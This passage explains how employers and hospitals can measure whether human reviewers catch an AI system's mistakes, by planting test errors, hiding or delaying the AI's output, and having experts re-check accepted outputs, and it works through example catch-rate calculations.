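Secret tests can damage reviewers' trust in their employer. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that tests happen, without saying when, and to agree beforehand how managers may use the results. If a team misses half of the planted errors, the likely causes include the display, the workload and the errors themselves. Punishing individuals would encourage false alarms and make people look for the tests instead of the AI's mistakes.

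People may learn to recognise planted items by an old date, unusual formatting, or details a colleague has mentioned. If reviewers catch a quarter of the planted errors because they recognise them as tests, and catch half of the rest, their measured catch rate will be 62.5%, although their true rate for ordinary errors is 50%. The employer can replace the planted items regularly and ask reviewers to guess which past cases were tests. If they guess no better than chance, recognition is probably not a serious problem.

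### Hiding or delaying the AI's output

A catch rate doesn't show whether the AI caused the mistakes that reviewers let through. Reviewers might have made some of them without the AI, as with the hotline's wrong flags. An employer can find out by hiding the AI's output in a random sample of cases and comparing reviewers' mistakes with and without it.

Suppose reviewers give the AI's wrong answer in 60% of the cases where they can see it and 25% of the cases where they can't. They would have made the same mistake 25% of the time anyway, so seeing the AI's answer added 35 percentage points. If the figures were 60% and 55%, the AI would have little influence, and the employer should focus on improving the reviewers' own judgement. The cases without AI would also show whether reviewers' skills are declining, which the colonoscopy study could not show reliably.

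Hiding the output is hard to justify if the AI clearly helps people. A hospital should not withhold a cancer-detection program from some patients just to test its doctors. Instead, in a random tenth of cases, it could delay the output until the doctor has recorded a first judgement. The doctor would then see the AI's answer before anything happens to the patient. Comparing the first and final judgements shows how often doctors give up a right answer after seeing the AI's and how often they correct a wrong one.

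Recording a first judgement may change how people use the AI, as it did for Spillner's participants. The hospital can check for this by comparing final decisions in the delayed cases with those in the other nine tenths. Spillner and colleagues suggest recording first judgements to learn how people's judgement complements the AI's, and then perhaps showing the AI's answer from the start in everyday use.

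### Re-checking accepted outputs

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes an AI actually makes. To find actual mistakes, an employer can take a random sample of cases in which the reviewer accepted the AI's output and have an independent expert work out the answers without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided.

Suppose reviewers see 10,000 outputs and overrule 300. The expert checks all 300 and finds that the AI was wrong on 50. She then checks 1,000 of the 9,700 accepted outputs and finds five more errors, which suggests that about 49 errors got through in total. The estimated catch rate is 50 out of 99, or about 51%.

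That figure is very uncertain because it depends on only five errors in the sample. The true number of errors that got through could plausibly be from 16 to 113, which gives a catch rate between 31% and 76%. After checking 1,300 outputs, the expert still knows much less than she would from 96 planted errors. She may also miss hard errors, which would make the reviewers look better than they are.

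The two methods work well together. A reviewer has already missed the errors that the expert finds in accepted outputs, so those errors are good ones to plant later, mixed with errors that reviewers caught. An employer that planted only missed errors would underestimate how often its reviewers catch mistakes.

A measured catch rate also lets the employer compare improving the review with improving the AI. Suppose tests of the benefits program confirm that reviewers catch 40% of its 2,000 errors, so 1,200 get through, and the regulator's limit is 1,000. The agency could meet the limit by raising the catch rate to 50%, or by keeping it at 40% and cutting the program's errors by a sixth, to about 1,670. Improving the program may well be easier, given how little the warnings and slower designs achieved. But reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, so the agency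 would have to measure the catch rate again after each major update.
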